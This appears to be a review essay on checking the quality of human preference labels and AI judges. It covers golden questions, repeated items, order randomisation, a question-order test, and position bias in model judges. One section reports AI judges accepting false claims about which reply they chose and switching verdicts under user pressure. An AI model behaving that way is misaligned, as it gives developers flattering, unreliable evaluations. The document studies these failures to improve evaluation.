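In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study bonuses for raters who pass hidden checks called golden questions, which look like any other item but have a clear answer. The researchers choose the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six public datasets they used, the most confident 10% of the model's predictions matched the recorded human choices more than 90% of the time.

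One trial tested two kinds of checks on 90 people recruited online: golden questions and obvious instructions such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, it compared people who passed every check with people who failed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the remaining items was larger for the golden questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters. This result doesn't show that a bonus makes raters more careful. Golden questions also provide little information about close pairs, where raters are most likely to waver.

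A pass-or-fail bonus also lets raters ease off as the number of checks grows, because those who work well above the pass mark become almost certain to pass and can drop to just above it. In their related paper *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare this bonus with pay that rises steadily with the score. They calculate how much the developer loses by not being able to observe effort directly, and find that quadrupling the number of checks cuts that loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to slightly less than half with a pass mark.

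The same paper proposes checking raters against themselves by giving them some items twice. If η is the share of items a rater judges carefully, the chance that two verdicts on the same item agree is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ is how often even a careful rater's second verdict is effectively a guess. If δ is .1, a rater who is always careful agrees with themselves 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items does so 86% of the time. About 50 repeated items would usually be enough to tell them apart. Checking raters against an expert takes more items, since two careful people can disagree. On three of four public datasets, Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 items per rater.

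The method relies on δ being small, but real preferences may be less stable than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two AI replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time, with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

If δ were zero, the formula would imply that these people were careful on only 36% of items. It seems more likely that many of their preferences were weak. The formula can't distinguish these explanations because agreement depends only on the product η(1 − δ), so a careful rater with weak preferences can have the same agreement rate as a careless one with strong preferences.

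Choices that people first marked "much better" stayed the same on repeat 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The project therefore tested its reward model only on the stronger preferences, which reduced the usable choices from 673 to 291. But there were only 75 repeats, so the 15-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Paying raters for agreeing with themselves could also backfire. A rater who always picks the longer reply will be perfectly consistent without reading either one, and so will a rater who always picks the first reply, unless the repeat reverses the display order. Both would earn more than raters who think afresh about close pairs and sometimes change their answers.

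### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random display order | An overall preference for one position | Opposite biases that cancel out | No extra labels, but the platform must record the order |
| Identical items repeated after a delay | Judgments that don't last | A bias or misreading that stays the same | One label per repeat, and raters must come back |
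| Duplicates in different words | Judgments that depend on wording | The same, plus instability that has nothing to do with wording | One label per duplicate, and someone must check that the meaning is the same |

Randomising the order takes almost no extra work, but small biases take a lot of data to find. If raters choose the first reply 55% of the time, a project needs about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If they choose it 52% of the time, it needs about 4,900.

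Reworded duplicates are informative only alongside identical repeats, which PluriHarms lacked. If raters contradict themselves on 30% of reworded items and 30% of identical ones, the rewording probably made no difference. If they contradict themselves on only 20% of identical items, the rewording probably accounts for the other 10 points, and that difference would be statistically significant with 200 items of each kind.

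Combining checks saves money but can make it unclear why a check failed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale. They later rated some pairs again with the replies in reverse order, and all the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. This suggests that neither the delay nor the order had much effect. If the ratings had changed more, the researchers couldn't have told whether delay or order was responsible. Similarity is also a more factual question than preference, so preferences might have changed more.

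Different raters in that project agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning, scoring .33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues explain why checking each rater's consistency over time can't resolve this kind of disagreement. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, each may still be perfectly consistent. To find the difference, a developer has to ask several questions about the same quality or interview raters about how they understand it.

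Ghafouri and colleagues accept that running every check on every item would cost too much, and suggest checking small subsets instead. In a project with 100,000 labels, repeating 5% of the items would estimate the overall rate of agreement to within about 1.5 percentage points. But if 500 raters share the work, each gets only ten repeats, far too few to judge an individual rater. It is still unknown how much checking it takes to improve the final model.

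### A QQ test for "helpful?" and "harmless?"

None of these checks tests the QQ equality, which requires asking two questions about the same reply in both orders. Suppose raters judge whether a reply is helpful and whether it is harmless, and about a quarter of them say yes to one question and no to the other. With 3,600 responses per order, the standard error of q is about one percentage point. If, for example, the two answers differ for 24% of raters in one order and 26% in the other, q is .02, which is just large enough to be significant.

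A project of that size would still have only a 50% chance of detecting a true q of .02. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 7,350 responses per order. At one minute per response and $14 an hour, the rate in the ChatGPT memory study, the labour would cost about $3,400.

Showing that q is close to zero takes slightly more data than that. In an audit of a language model, Kang decided in advance to count any value within .02 of zero as satisfying the equality. Earlier simulations of people who only partly revise their opinions had given values below .015, so this range includes those values. If the true q is zero, a project needs about 8,000 responses per order for an 80% chance of confirming that q is within the range.

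Projects of this size already exist. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people each judged 400 pairs of answers, choosing which one seemed more human and which one they preferred, for a total of 40,000 pairs of judgments. But both questions appeared on the same screen, so a rater could think about the second before answering the first. The sample sizes above also assume a new person for each response, while this study reused the same 100 people.

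A proper test would need to control what raters see and when:

1. Define "helpful" and "harmless" at the start, in the same way for everyone, because a definition shown between the questions would add new information.
2. Show a short reply on its own, then remove it. Rereading it for the second question could change the rater's opinion for reasons unrelated to the first answer.
3. Ask the two questions on separate screens, with no way to go back.
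4. Choose the order at random for each reply. Raters who knew that the harm question always came first might read every reply looking for harm.
5. Use each reply equally often in both orders, and calculate the uncertainty from differences between raters.

After the first reply, raters will know that both questions are coming. This is true whichever question comes first, so the equality should still hold, but raters may start thinking about both questions as they read, which would weaken the order effect. The safest solution is to take only one reply from each rater, but this would require thousands of people.

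The replies should be borderline, so that the order could matter. With 3,600 responses per order, a shift of about 2.3 percentage points in the share who call a reply helpful would be statistically significant. A developer should look for such a shift before interpreting q.

The test could fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose 60% of raters call a reply helpful when asked that first, 90% call it harmless when asked that first, and the two opinions are unrelated. Suppose also that raters who have just called a reply harmful never go on to call it helpful, and that the questions don't otherwise influence each other. The two answers differ for 42% of raters when helpfulness comes first. This drops to 36% when harmlessness comes first, because the 10% who see harm now answer no to both questions, so q is 6 points.

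The repetition here is uneven because raters repeat a "no" about harm but no other answer. A q clearly different from zero would suggest that repetition was uneven in a similar way, or that something other than the first answer, such as new information between the questions, changed the second judgment.

A developer who only wants better labels may not need to know q. If the share of "helpful" answers changes with the order of the questions, the developer can give the two questions to different raters, whatever the value of q.

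### AI judges under false attribution and pressure

AI judges don't get tired and can reread a reply without remembering it, but some can be persuaded that they made a choice they didn't make. Wu had fifteen models compare 200 pairs of replies and explain their choices. The next message congratulated the model on preferring the reply it hadn't chosen and asked it to say more.

Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33%. The human raters missed 91% of swaps, but they had a harder task because they had to rely on memory, while the models still had their original answer and reasons in the conversation.

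Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had stated their choice without giving reasons. Four of the fifteen models accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted it. The label was still visible in every case, so some models seem to rely on their written reasons to recognise a choice as their own.

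Social pressure changed the models' choices far more often. In this version, the message described the model's choice correctly, then said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models, because a coding error mixed the two conditions for the rest.

A model that gives in to pressure may know what it chose and defer to the user anyway, so giving in isn't the same as choice blindness. Deferring may sometimes be right. Wu also reports that models accepted false statements more often when their original preference was weak, but Wu counts a preference as weak when it disagreed with the dataset's human label, which doesn't measure how sure the model was.

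An automatic rating system normally collects one verdict without challenging it, so this kind of pressure should be rare. It could still come from the prompt, for example if the instructions hint at which reply the developer expects to win. The fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may behave differently.

### Why Kang's test was uninformative

Kang tested the QQ equality on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 18 pairs of questions, mostly from opinion polls. Kang entered each possible answer to the first question into the conversation and read off the probability the model gave to each answer to the second question. Kang then repeated this with the questions in the other order, which gave everything needed to calculate q.

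The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, but the failures are weak evidence about how the model makes judgments. For 17 pairs, the model was more than 99% certain of its answer at most of the points where Kang measured it. A poll's percentages combine the answers of many people who differ, but this model behaved like one respondent who is nearly always sure. If a change of order flips even one of its answers, q can jump from 0 to 100 points.

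The answer labels also had a large effect. Kang presented the options as A and B, then swapped the letters. For 4 of the 13 pairs tested this way, the swap changed whether the equality held. For another pair, q went from −56 points to +92. When asked to answer as a survey respondent, the model was still near-certain on 7 of the 8 pairs tested.

Kang recommends checking that a model's answers vary enough before interpreting q. Sampling the same model repeatedly would add some variation, but it wouldn't create a population with different opinions. Combining several models or personas would come closer to a poll, as long as the mix was the same in both orders.

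### Order bias in AI judges

Display order is easier to study, and some AI judges are strongly affected by it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 models pairs of replies in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. These are the results for six of the models:

| Judge | Distance from 50%, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
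| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Newer and larger models tended to be less biased, but there were exceptions. GPT-5.4 was over six times as far from 50% as its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, the two most biased judges, had reliability scores above .95 when they judged the same items again. A judge that always chose the first reply would give the same answers every time, so repeating items in the same order can't detect this bias. Norman and colleagues also used a setting that removes most of the randomness in a model's answers. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much lower agreement between repeated runs on the same benchmark, with scores of .27 for Llama 3.1 and .51 for DeepSeek-R1.

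The same model can also favour different positions on different tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). But in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected the model's verdict in 329 comparisons of text summaries, and it chose whichever summary came second in 83% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test, but its verdict depended on order in 908 of the summary comparisons, and it chose the second summary both times in 87% of those. A correction estimated on one task may therefore make another task worse. *DIAL* (2026) instead includes display order in the statistical model it uses to combine several judges' verdicts.

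Developers can check for order bias more easily in an AI judge than in a person, because a person who has compared A with B can't then compare B with A as if for the first time. With an AI judge, the developer can start a new conversation and reverse the order of the replies. This doubles the number of judgments needed for each pair. If the two verdicts disagree, the developer can record a tie or send the pair to a human rater.
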